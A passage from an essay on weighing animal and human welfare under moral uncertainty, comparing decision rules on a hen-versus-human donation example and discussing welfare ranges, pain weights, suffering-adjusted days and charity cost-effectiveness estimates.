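It does not prevent fanaticism either. If the donor has only 1% credence in the list theory, squaring the probability raises the k at which people win from 651 to 65,001, but a more extreme theory can still dominate.

### Giving each theory equal say

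Some philosophers would rescale the theories so that each has the same influence for a given credence, and then average as before. Ted Lockhart proposed equalising their ranges, so that the best option scores 1 on every theory and the worst scores 0:

normalised value = (v − lowest v) ÷ (highest v − lowest v)

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, a measure of how spread out a theory's values are:

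normalised value = (v − average v) ÷ standard deviation of v

They recommend this only for theories with no common unit. They argue that Lockhart's method gives too much influence to theories that sort every option into two groups. Their example is someone with 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the best and worst outcomes each affect 10 billion lives, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Equalising the ranges over all possible decisions makes a lie count as much as condemning 10 billion people to lives of agony, so this person could not lie to a murderer to save their own family. Equalising the variance reduces the influence of the theory against lying, because so many of its values are at the two extremes.

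They also argue, more formally, that two theories with the same standard deviation have equal influence on a decision. A theory on which all options are equally good has no influence, and the standard deviation measures how far a theory is from this.

Both methods give the same result in the hen decision because, with only two options, each theory scores its preferred option one step above the other. Below a k of 7.5, both theories prefer the hens. Above it, they disagree and their scores cancel out at equal credence, so any difference in credence decides. The rule therefore ignores the stakes, which Baker considers too great a sacrifice for avoiding fanaticism. A k of 8, at which the list theory barely favours people, produces the same tie as a k of 8,000.

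Adding the option of doing nothing, which is worth 0 on both theories, breaks the tie. These are the scores at a k of 50 with equal ranges:

| | Hedonism | List theory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human year | 0.133 | 1 | 0.567 |
| Hen reform | 1 | 0.15 | 0.575 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hen reform now wins narrowly, and would do so for any k up to 56.25. But suppose we add a research programme that harms hens as much as the reform helps them and produces just enough knowledge to offset that harm on the list theory. Nobody would choose this option, since it is worth −7.5 under hedonism and 0 on the list theory. Yet adding it doubles the range of values under hedonism, which raises the human year's average score to 0.783 while the reform's stays at 0.575, so the human year now wins. Equalising the variance instead of the range produces the same reversal.

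MacAskill and colleagues accept this kind of dependence on the available options, with some hesitation. They could avoid it by rescaling each theory over every conceivable option, but nobody could carry out the calculation. Rescaling within each decision also exposes the method to Gustafsson's problem. In the example of the three offers, two theories would again outweigh one on each offer, so the method would accept all three.

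Holding the human range constant resembles applying Lockhart's method to all the states a human can be in. Applying the method to all the states a hen can be in would hold the hen's range constant. Because the list theory adds nothing to the hen's range, the results would match those for holding pain constant, and people would win when k is above 14. Equal treatment of theories is therefore no reason to prefer the human range as the unit. Someone who prefers it needs a separate argument, such as the appeal to introspection.

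### A moral parliament

Nick Bostrom and others have suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credibility. This limits each theory's influence, however much is at stake according to that theory, and doesn't require a common unit. In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, St. Jules suggests such a parliament as one way to combine answers that use different human units.

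The proposal's main weakness is that it has no rule for how the parliament decides. With ten delegates for each theory, a simple majority vote on the hen decision is tied whenever k exceeds 7.5. Other voting systems may break the tie for poor reasons. Under the Borda rule, for example, each delegate gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. If the choice is between the human year, the hen reform and nothing, the first two tie. Adding a second hen reform that is slightly worse than the first is enough to break the tie in favour of the first reform. The hedonist delegates rank both reforms above the human year, so each gives the better reform three points and the human year one. Each list theorist gives the human year three points and the better reform two. Each pair of one hedonist and one list theorist therefore gives the better reform five points and the human year four.

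MacAskill and colleagues would prevent this by giving each option a size and dividing that size when one option becomes two. But someone then has to decide whether the second reform is a new option or part of an old one.

Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets users try these rules with their own credences. Two of its built-in worldviews closely match the theories in the hen decision. One counts only pleasure and pain, and its default weights for animals come from the Moral Weight Project. The other gives flourishing as much importance as pleasure and pain, and its weights for animals are much lower because animals presumably cannot flourish in the relevant sense.

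The tool's makers tested it with a parliament modelled on a 2019 survey of effective altruists. Various kinds of utilitarian held two-thirds of the seats, and the parliament chose among nine projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. Under My Favourite Theory, the money went to preventing catastrophes. Maximising expected choiceworthiness divided it between shrimp and AI safety, and ranked-choice voting gave all of it to shrimp. Approval voting and two forms of bargaining spread it widely, partly because projects in the model do less good per dollar as they grow. In a separate exercise on choosing which animals to help, Rethink Priorities found that the Borda rule and ranked-choice voting both selected shrimp, but warned that the welfare ranges behind this result are contentious.

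### Dividing the money by bargaining

Voting and averaging usually give the whole sum to one cause. Under expected choiceworthiness with pain held constant, all of the donor's money goes to hens if k is 13.9 and to people if k is 14.1. Kaczmarek and colleagues think that dividing donations in proportion to credence is often more sensible, and note that some large philanthropists already do something similar. Their theory builds on Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022). It imagines a representative for each theory, who owns a share of the budget equal to the donor's credence in that theory. The representatives spend their shares as they think best unless they can all do better by making a deal.

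In the hen decision, the two representatives have no deal to make. If k is below 7.5, both give to the hens. If k is higher, each spends half the budget on a different option, and together they buy a year in the barn for 50 hens and half a healthy year for a person, whether k is 8 or 8,000.

A third charity could change this. Suppose that k is 50 and that, for the same sum, the charity relieves human pain worth 5 units and enables its patients to return to their work and friends, which brings its total value on the list theory to 34. Dividing the budget equally between the original options is worth 4.25 under hedonism and 28.75 on the list theory, so both representatives would rather fund the new charity. To choose among possible deals, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a formula from the mathematician John Nash, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains:

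(v₁(deal) − v₁(no deal)) × (v₂(deal) − v₂(no deal))

For the new charity, this product is 0.75 × 5.25 = 3.94, which is higher than for any mixture of the three options. Multiplying all of one theory's values by ten would multiply every product by ten and leave the best deal unchanged, so the theories need no common unit. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would instead fund the hens if the unit holds the human range constant, and the human year if it holds pain constant.

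Bargaining also gives a sensible answer in a case involving moral status. Ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and floodwater is rising. Blocking a shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns the others, while leaving both open saves six giraffes and 12 canaries. Someone is evenly torn between Peter Singer's view, on which each canary counts as much as a giraffe, and Kagan's, on which it counts a quarter as much. If the representatives tossed a coin to decide which shaft to block, the average result would be worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Leaving both shafts open is worth 18 and 9, so they agree to do that. (Kaczmarek and colleagues give 16 and 8, which does not match the number of survivors but leads to the same agreement.)

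The method can be wasteful when one theory has little at stake. If k is 8, giving half of the money to people instead of hens gains 0.25 units under the list theory and loses 3.25 under hedonism. Most donors would surely let hedonism decide then. Bargaining leads to this result only if the list theory's representative can get something in return, for example in another decision.

So it matters which decisions the representatives consider together. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) imagine Jenny, who must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and also between giving $1 million to homeless people and using it to reduce the risk of extinction. She is evenly divided between utilitarianism, under which the donation matters far more, and common-sense morality, under which not killing matters far more. If she considers the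 choices together, each theory's representative concedes the choice that matters less under that theory, so she kills nobody and donates to reduce the risk of extinction. If she takes the choices one at a time, the best bargain available is a coin toss for each.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that people should consider together everything they can decide now. Jenny can easily decide both matters at once, though nobody can plan every choice for the rest of their life. This answer is reasonable for Jenny but less helpful to a foundation that makes hundreds of grants over many years and could plan for one year or for ten.

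### When the choice of rule matters

The rules give these results for the hen decision when the human year and the hen reform are the only options. "Either" means the rule doesn't determine which to choose.

| | k = 3, even credence | k = 10, even credence | k = 50, even credence | k = 50, 80% hedonism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory or option | Hens | Either | Either | Hens |
| Expected choiceworthiness, human range constant | Hens | Hens | Hens | Hens |
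| Expected choiceworthiness, pain constant | Hens | Hens | People | People |
| Equal range or variance | Hens | Either | Either | Hens |
| Parliament, majority vote | Hens | Either | Either | Hens |
| Bargaining | Hens | Half each | Half each | 80% to hens |

At a k of 3, the choice of rule makes no difference. Even at Fischer's cautious limit of 10, a donor with evenly split credence would not give all the money to people under any rule. At a k of 50, the result depends on the rule. A donor with 80% credence in hedonism would give everything to people under one version of expected choiceworthiness and everything to hens under the other.

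These thresholds depend on how good the hen reform is. If the reform is worth R healthy human years under hedonism, the list theory favours people once k exceeds R, and expected choiceworthiness with pain constant favours them once k exceeds 2R − 1. Karnofsky's estimate for hen campaigns, adjusted for a range of 0.3, puts R at 3,000, so every rule in the table would favour the hens unless k were in the thousands. With AGB's figure of 3.3, the thresholds fall to 3.3 and 5.6, so a donor who used that figure would have to choose a rule even if k were as low as 4.

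Real decisions involve more theories and more projects, so the choice of method matters more. In *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, Marcus Davis (2025), the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, used the parliament tool to compare methods under the same moral and empirical assumptions. Davis reports that the choice of method alone could send at least three-quarters of the money to global health, to animal welfare or to preventing catastrophes. Adding a tenth project, on the worst methods of pest control, changed the allocation substantially under the Borda rule but only slightly under the other methods.

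Davis thinks the arguments for any particular method are too weak to justify much confidence in it, and that someone unsure about both theories and methods would probably not strongly favour any of the three areas. This is plausible for a donor in the situation shown in the table's third column. But dividing one's confidence among the rules requires a further rule for combining them, and nobody has a better argument for that further rule. Evidence about k, or about how much hen campaigns achieve per dollar, would help such a donor more, because it could move the decision into the range where the rules agree.

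## What the figures can and cannot tell someone setting priorities

A donor who has chosen a decision rule still needs numbers to put into it. Many people use the welfare ranges that Rethink Priorities published in 2023, and a few common mistakes in using them can make the results badly wrong.

### Common misreadings

A welfare range concerns the intensity of feelings at a time, so Fischer wants users to adjust at least for lifespan and average welfare when comparing the value of saving different animals. Suppose a person in full health would live another 40 years, while a hen halfway between neutral and her best state would live one more. The median welfare range for chickens is 0.332. If only welfare counts, saving the person preserves 40 healthy human years and saving the hen preserves 0.332 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.17. It would take about 240 such hens to match the person, rather than the three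 implied by the median alone. Fischer has seen people skip these adjustments and also invert the ratio, concluding that 100 humans are worth about 33 chickens. Even without the adjustments, the median would make 100 chickens worth about 33 humans.

Even 240 doesn't measure how much hens matter overall. Fischer observes that many donors want one number per species for the total strength of their reasons to help its members, and the project doesn't provide that. Someone who thinks bees feel more than a little might still save a person rather than several beehives, either out of partiality towards humans or because they doubt that many small harms add up to a large one.

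How much an animal needs help also depends on how badly off it is, so a wide welfare range doesn't by itself mean great need. The pig's median range of 0.515 is higher than the chicken's, but a pig a tenth of the way from neutral to its worst state loses the equivalent of only 0.05 of a healthy human year per year, while a caged hen halfway to her worst state loses 0.17.

The published figures already include a discount for the chance that an animal isn't sentient. Multiplying the carp's median of 0.089 by a 33% probability of sentience would apply that discount twice and give 0.03. Readers who disagree with the probability need to divide by it before multiplying by their own. The 2023 mean for carp is 0.175 and assumes an average probability of about 0.45, so someone who thinks carp are 80% likely to be sentient would use roughly 0.175 ÷ 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.31.

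A median can also differ greatly from an expected value. A lottery ticket with a 40% chance of paying $100 has a median payout of zero and an expected payout of $40. For black soldier flies, the 2023 median is 0.013 and the mean is 0.044, so a funder who maximises expected welfare but uses the median underweights the flies by a factor of more than three. Fischer has nevertheless tentatively suggested the medians as placeholders because extreme values pull the means upwards, and this is sensible for someone who distrusts those values.

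Finally, the figures are much less precise than they look. Suppose a pig reform is better than a hen reform only if the hen's range is less than 0.8 of the pig's. The ratio is 0.64 using the 2023 medians and 0.91 using the 2024 means, so the answer depends on which set one uses. Fischer discourages using the numbers where that much precision matters. The broad claims that the team trusts more don't show which reform is better either, since they allow one vertebrate's range to be up to double another's. A donor facing this choice should therefore decide on other grounds.

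### From a welfare range to a comparison of charities

A welfare range is only one input to a comparison between charities. For a reform to farming, the calculation is roughly:

DALYs averted per dollar = animals helped per dollar × years of benefit × DALYs averted per animal-year

The number of animals helped has to allow for the chance that the campaign fails and for reforms companies would have made anyway. The last term depends on the animal's welfare range, on how much the reform improves its life and on where the neutral point lies within that range.

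Vasco Grilo's *Cost-effectiveness of corporate campaigns for chicken welfare* (2024) compares these campaigns with the top global health charities recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Grilo estimates that cage-free campaigns avert 4.59 DALYs per dollar, and that campaigns for broilers, chickens raised for meat, avert 1.67. In *Cost effectiveness of buying organic instead of barn eggs*, he puts the health charities at 0.00994 DALYs per dollar, or about $100 per DALY. On these figures, the cage-free campaigns do 462 times as much good per dollar as the health charities, and the broiler campaigns 168 times as much.

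Grilo had earlier estimated 15 DALYs per dollar for chicken campaigns, using an intensity for "disabling" pain ten times that in the 2024 calculation and assuming that a dollar improves 8.2 chicken-years. Each improved chicken-year would then avert 15 ÷ 8.2 = 1.8 DALYs. On a symmetrical scale with a welfare range of 0.332, moving a chicken from its worst possible state to its best for a whole year would avert only 0.66 DALYs. The pain weights had therefore placed ordinary farm suffering far below the bottom of the scale. The same problem can arise whenever someone multiplies a welfare range by separate pain weights, so it is worth checking that the result stays within the scale.

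More recent figures for the number of hens helped per dollar give a lower result. The Humane League's *Cost effectiveness of THL’s corporate cage free campaigns* uses data from 2015 to 2024 and estimates that each dollar has spared about two hens from cages. Suppose each hen benefits for one year, the reform removes a quarter of her negative range, and her range is 0.40, the mean in the 2024 book. With symmetrical scales, a dollar averts 2 × 1 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.2 DALYs, about 20 times as much as GiveWell's top charities. The table changes one input at a time. The intervals for years of benefit and for the share of the negative range are invented, while the welfare range interval is from 2023.

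| Input | Interval | Multiple of GiveWell's top charities |
|---|---|---|
| Hens helped per dollar | 2 to 11 | 20 to 111 |
| Years of benefit | 0.5 to 5 | 10 to 101 |
| Share of negative range removed | 0.1 to 0.5 | 8 to 40 |
| Hen's welfare range | 0.002 to 0.869 | 0.1 to 44 |

The higher number comes from Animal Charity Evaluators' review *The Humane League*, which estimates that the charity's cage-free accountability work helps about 11 hens per dollar but calls the figure highly uncertain. That work holds companies to promises they have already made, whereas The Humane League's own estimate also includes the cost of winning those promises. For a donor who wants to fund new campaigns, a figure nearer to two hens per dollar is probably a better starting point.

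The years of benefit are hard to estimate because a campaign may only bring forward a change that would have come later. Vince Mak, who manages charity evaluations at Animal Charity Evaluators, calls them among the most uncertain inputs in most of its analyses, according to *My answers to Animal Charity Evaluators’ questions about cost-effectiveness analyses*.

The location of neutral matters less in this example. If 90% of the hen's range lies below neutral, the multiple rises from 20 to 36, and if no human state is worse than neutral, it falls to 10. (Readers who check such adjustments against the 2023 post by Rethink Priorities should know that it gives 0.225 DALYs for its lopsided hen, where the correct figure is 0.0225.)

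The welfare range has the widest interval in the table, but its low end comes from the neuron-count model. If the hen's welfare range is instead between 0.1 and 1, as the team's broad claim about vertebrates implies, the multiple is between 5 and 50. The number of hens and the years of benefit then matter about as much as the welfare range does.

The health charities and the hen campaigns tie if a hen's welfare range is 0.02, assuming two hens per dollar, or about 0.0007 on Grilo's 2024 figures. An estimate based on neuron counts, 0.0026, falls between the two, so someone who accepts it should prefer the health charities on the first set of inputs and the hen campaigns on the second. Donors who have already decided to help hens can ignore the welfare range, because it cancels out when they compare two hen charities.

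### How bad one pain is compared with another

Researchers often estimate how much a reform improves an animal's life using a scale from the Welfare Footprint Institute, which sorts pain into annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating. An animal in hurtful pain is aware of it most of the time. Excruciating pain, such as the pain of severe burns over much of the body, is intolerable even for a few seconds. To add up hours in different categories, researchers have to give each category a weight.

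These weights can determine whether a reform is good at all. A hypothetical housing system spares each hen 200 hours of hurtful pain but causes one extra hour of excruciating pain. The net effect is equivalent to 150 fewer hours of hurtful pain if excruciating pain is 50 times as bad, but 800 more hours if it is 1,000 times as bad. The choice between cage-free housing and furnished cages (larger cages with perches and nests) is a partly similar real case. The institute estimates that cage-free hens have less annoying and hurtful pain, but it is unclear whether they have less disabling and excruciating pain.

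In 2025 Ambitious Impact (AIM), a charity that helps people found new charities, treated excruciating pain as about 1,000 times as bad as hurtful pain, a compromise between two sets of evidence that gave ratios of about 7 and 63,000. In 2026 AIM lowered the ratio to about 48. Grilo objected that at that ratio 16 hours of hurtful pain is as bad as 20 minutes of severe burning or dismemberment, and thinks practically everyone would prefer the 16 hours.

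A defender of the lower ratio cited a study of 37 women who had just been through labour. About a third of them would rather have two hours of pain at 9 out of 10 than 18 hours at 1 out of 10. Grilo doubts that their 9 out of 10 was excruciating in the institute's sense. The study is weak evidence for any particular ratio between the institute's categories, because the women rated their pain on a different scale.

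### Suffering-adjusted days

AIM combines pain weights and welfare ranges in a unit called the suffering-adjusted day, or SAD. One SAD is as bad as one day of disabling pain for one human. Charity Entrepreneurship's *SADs (Suffering-Adjusted Days)* (2024), published under the name of AIM's programme for founding charities, gives the main formula:

SADs = probability of sentience × welfare range × days in pain, weighted by intensity

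Suppose a hen has a 90% chance of being sentient and a welfare range of 0.4 if she is. In a year she has 10 days of disabling pain and 50 days of hurtful pain, and each hurtful day counts as 0.244 of a disabling one, as in AIM's 2026 weights. Her year contains 0.9 × 0.4 × (10 + 50 × 0.244) ≈ 8 SADs.

In the 2024 version, AIM averages this with a second, lower-weighted estimate based on how many animals die in each system. It takes its welfare ranges from Rethink Priorities, with and without neuron counts. Because those ranges may already include a discount for sentience, AIM also gives some weight to leaving out the separate probability of sentience. This reduces the double discount but doesn't remove it. Starting from ranges that assume the animal is sentient would be simpler.

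Since April 2026, AIM has prioritized separate results for each category of pain and has kept the single total for information only. Morgan Fairless of AIM doubts that research will ever make the weights between categories very clear. Fairless would rather fund studies of how much pain different farming systems cause, and thinks the separate results already allow reasonable guesses about which projects are cost-effective.

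Grilo replied that comparisons between species are even less certain than comparisons between pains. If the intensity of a pain is proportional to an animal's neuron count raised to some power between 0 and 1, an hour of disabling pain for a shrimp is between a millionth as bad as an hour for a human and just as bad. (Grilo's comment gives a lower limit of 10⁻¹², which would require an exponent of 2.) By its own reasoning, AIM should therefore also show results before any adjustment for species. The Welfare Footprint Institute's *Frequently asked questions* describes a similar arrangement, with scaling between species as an optional last step.

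Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities to donors, adapted SADs for its 2025 reviews. According to its *Evaluation Criteria*, it does not estimate SADs when an input could plausibly vary by orders of magnitude, and instead counts something simpler, such as the number of animals spared. It acknowledges that these counts are much less useful for comparing charities.

The evaluator doesn't seem to apply this rule to welfare ranges. Its 2025 review gives 17 to 351 SADs averted per dollar for The Humane League's cage-free work, but only 42 to 52 for a programme that helps shrimp farmers stun shrimp before slaughter, although scientists know far less about shrimp than about hens. The evaluator told a reader that the shrimp interval covers uncertainty about how many animals benefit but uses a single value for the SADs per animal. In the 2023 estimates, the shrimp's welfare range alone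 runs from 0 to 1.149. A donor who saw only the two intervals could easily conclude that the shrimp programme was the safer choice.

### Cost-benefit analysis by governments

Governments also have to weigh benefits to animals against costs to people, and they mostly do so without welfare ranges. In *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions*, Dusel and Wieck (2025) reviewed 73 publications and found that analysts usually ignore effects on animals or count them only through effects on humans, such as farmers' costs and shoppers' willingness to pay. For policies that mainly aim to help animals, analysts in the European Union and the United Kingdom do consider the animals' own welfare, but they describe the benefits in words or in units other than money. Some also calculate a policy's cost per animal, but none of these methods shows whether the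 benefits outweigh the costs.

Dusel and Wieck turn the literature into a checklist for analysts who want to go further. The first step is deciding how to measure welfare, which means choosing between hedonism, desire theories and objective lists. They find that the most developed studies, which work through a case with real data, mostly assume hedonism. They also report that hedonism gives estimates of animals' capacity for welfare three or ten times smaller than an objective list does. This misstates Fischer's argument about Tortured Tim, in which three and ten are upper limits on the difference, not estimates. An analyst who multiplied by three on this basis would be using an upper limit as if it were an estimate.

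*Monetizing Animal Welfare Impacts for Benefit–Cost Analysis* (Budolfson, Espinosa and colleagues, 2024) explains why shoppers' willingness to pay is a poor measure of animals' own welfare. For example, a United States programme vaccinates wild animals against rabies to protect people, pets and livestock. It also spares foxes and raccoons a terrible disease, but economic assessments leave this benefit out because nobody pays for it.

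One proposal is to score an animal's year on a scale from 0 to 1, multiply the score by the animal's relative welfare range, and multiply the result by the dollar value economists put on a healthy year of human life. In the proposal's example, larger cages improve a hen's year by 0.25, her relative range is 0.0029 (based on neurons in the forebrain), and a healthy human year is worth $580,000. The reform is worth 0.25 × 0.0029 × $580,000 = $420.50 per hen. With the Moral Weight Project's median of 0.332, the same reform would be worth about $48,000 per hen. A regulator using that figure would approve almost any improvement to the cages, regardless of cost.

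Neither figure is suitable for a donor. The $580,000 is an estimate of what a healthy year is worth, but GiveWell's top charities can provide one for about $100. At that price, the reform is worth about $8 per hen if a hen's welfare range is 0.332, because a donor could buy the same amount of human welfare for that much.

Budolfson and colleagues intend such estimates mainly for testing whether a decision changes when the inputs do. In their example, an ethics committee is considering a drug trial on 20 chimpanzees. Each animal would lose 8 healthy chimpanzee years, and the committee assumes a relative range of 0.85, so the total loss is equivalent to 20 × 8 × 0.85 = 136 healthy human years. If the drug's expected benefit is 2 healthy years for each person who would take it annually, more than 68 people must need it for the benefit to exceed the loss. With a range of 0.3, the threshold would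 be 24. If the disease affects thousands of people a year, the committee doesn't need to know the chimpanzee's range precisely.

They also point out that many farm policies change how many animals exist. Standard cost-benefit analysis has no agreed way to value creating or preventing a life, and better welfare ranges would not provide one.

The British government funded *Provision of a method for the economic valuation of animal welfare benefits* (2025), a report for its environment and food department. The report combines welfare assessments from a panel of experts with an economic valuation, for use in appraising policies.

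### Soil animals and bacteria

Rethink Priorities estimated welfare ranges for eleven species. In *More animal farming increases animal welfare if soil animals have negative lives?*, Grilo estimates ranges for other species from neuron counts, using a formula of the same form as Budolfson and Spears's with an exponent of 0.188. Grilo got the exponent by fitting a line to the logarithms of the 2024 book's estimates, and the formula explains 78.6% of their variance. The exponent is so small that an animal needs about 209,000 times as many neurons to have ten times the range. The formula gives a nematode, a tiny worm with around 300 neurons, a range of about 0.026.

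A good fit doesn't show that neurons produce welfare. The book covers few species, and the smaller ones score lower partly because scientists have studied them less. Grilo most needs the formula for animals as simple as nematodes, but it is least reliable there because no estimate in the book tests it on animals like them. The shrimp in the book have about 86,000 neurons, nearly 300 times as many as a nematode.

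Soil animals are so numerous that, under the formula, the effects of food production on them outweigh the effects on farmed animals. Farmland contains fewer soil animals than the land it replaces, so producing food reduces their numbers. With an exponent of 0.19, Grilo finds that the effect on soil animals is 1,330 times as large as the effect on the farmed animals for shrimp, and 1.76 billion times as large for milk. Even with an exponent of 1, it is 15 and 4,010 times as large. Grilo assumes that soil animals have bad lives and therefore recommends eating more beef, which uses the most land. But Grilo considers it quite possible that their lives are good, which would reverse the recommendation.

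In *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*, Grilo extends the project's models to even simpler organisms. Grilo used Rethink Priorities' scores for nematodes and bacteria from two of the nine models and set the other seven to zero to get a lower limit. Bacteria received a 0.46% chance of sentience and a welfare range of 0.0000385 after the discount. Since there are about 10³⁰ bacteria, their combined welfare range came to nearly five million billion times that of all humans.

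Grilo doesn't believe this result and traces it to the scoring. One of the two models gives equal weight to 37 traits related to pleasure and pain. Because a "likely no" still means a 12.5% chance, on average, of having the trait, each "likely no" adds 0.125 ÷ 37 = 0.0034 to an organism's range, however simple the organism is. An organism with a "likely no" for every trait would score 0.125.

Fischer replied that the models have no implications for plants, nematodes or bacteria, because his team built them to help with questions that decision-makers actually face. Examples are whether to rule out insects entirely, and whether hens matter so much more than carp that they should come first despite the difference in numbers. Roughly, he thinks the method doesn't apply where the probability of sentience is extremely low, though he has no exact threshold. Estimates for nematodes would need a separate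 project, for which his organisation had no funding.

Restricting a model to the cases it was built for is reasonable, and the result for bacteria is clearly an artefact of the scoring. But Grilo's response also has merit. If the method goes wrong for nematodes, we should trust it less for black soldier flies, which are not so different and are in the book. Every "likely no" raises a fly's score in the same way, although counting unknown traits as absent lowers it.

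Fischer's restriction also excludes fewer animals than it might seem to. Ants have nearly three times as many neurons as shrimp, and the project was meant to cover adult insects. Grilo estimated that cage-free campaigns harm soil ants and termites about 20 times as much as they help hens, even after assigning zero welfare to every animal with fewer neurons than those in the book. That estimate depends on guesses about how the campaigns change land use and whether an ant's life is good or bad. Nobody has good evidence on either, so it gives a donor little reason to reverse a decision about hens.

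A species' estimate may not apply at every age. Someone asked Fischer about very young shrimp, which drift like plankton and don't have to search for food. He guessed that their capacities are closer to those of grubs than to those of young crickets, but stressed that he had not looked into it.

### Artificial systems

Fischer thinks that, under hedonism, estimating a welfare range for an AI system is basically intractable at present. The project's inference from traits to feelings relies on the animals being biological organisms like us. There is no reason to think that any state of an AI system is the same type of state as an animal's pain, so even if a system passed every test for reversal learning, that would not be evidence of how intensely it feels. Fischer considers the question more manageable on other theories of welfare, but says it would need a different method.

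Shiller doubts whether there is a fact about how bad an insect's state is compared with human pain. That doubt would presumably be greater for a system that shares no evolutionary history with humans.

### Reporting a result

Anyone who publishes a comparison between species should say which theory of welfare it assumes, whether the ranges are means or medians, which year they come from and whether they already include a discount for uncertainty about sentience. Otherwise readers cannot replace the assumptions they reject.

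Grilo's advice to AIM is a good model for presenting these estimates. A report would first give the days of annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating pain that a dollar averts, then combine these into equivalent days of disabling pain, and only then adjust for species. Readers could stop before any step they found too speculative. Grilo would still include the final total, because people who refuse to state a trade-off between species still make one when they decide where to give.

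The results should also show what happens under different theories, and when several inputs change together. For the cage-free comparison, with one year of benefit per hen and a quarter of her negative range removed, the multiples of GiveWell's top charities are:

| Assumptions | 2 hens per dollar | 11 hens per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism, range of 0.40 | 20 | 111 |
| Hedonism, neuron counts (0.0026) | 0.13 | 0.7 |
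| Equal ranges, 88% chance of sentience | 44 | 243 |
| Objective list, human year worth 10 times as much | 2 | 11 |

The last row starts from a range of 0.40 and assumes that the objective list adds nothing to the hen's gain. The health charities do better only in the row for neuron counts. Under hedonism, the two kinds of charity tie at a range of 0.02 if a dollar helps two hens and at 0.0036 if it helps 11. A hedonist who is confident that a hen's range is above 0.02 can choose the hen campaigns in either case, without accepting 0.40 or any other single figure.
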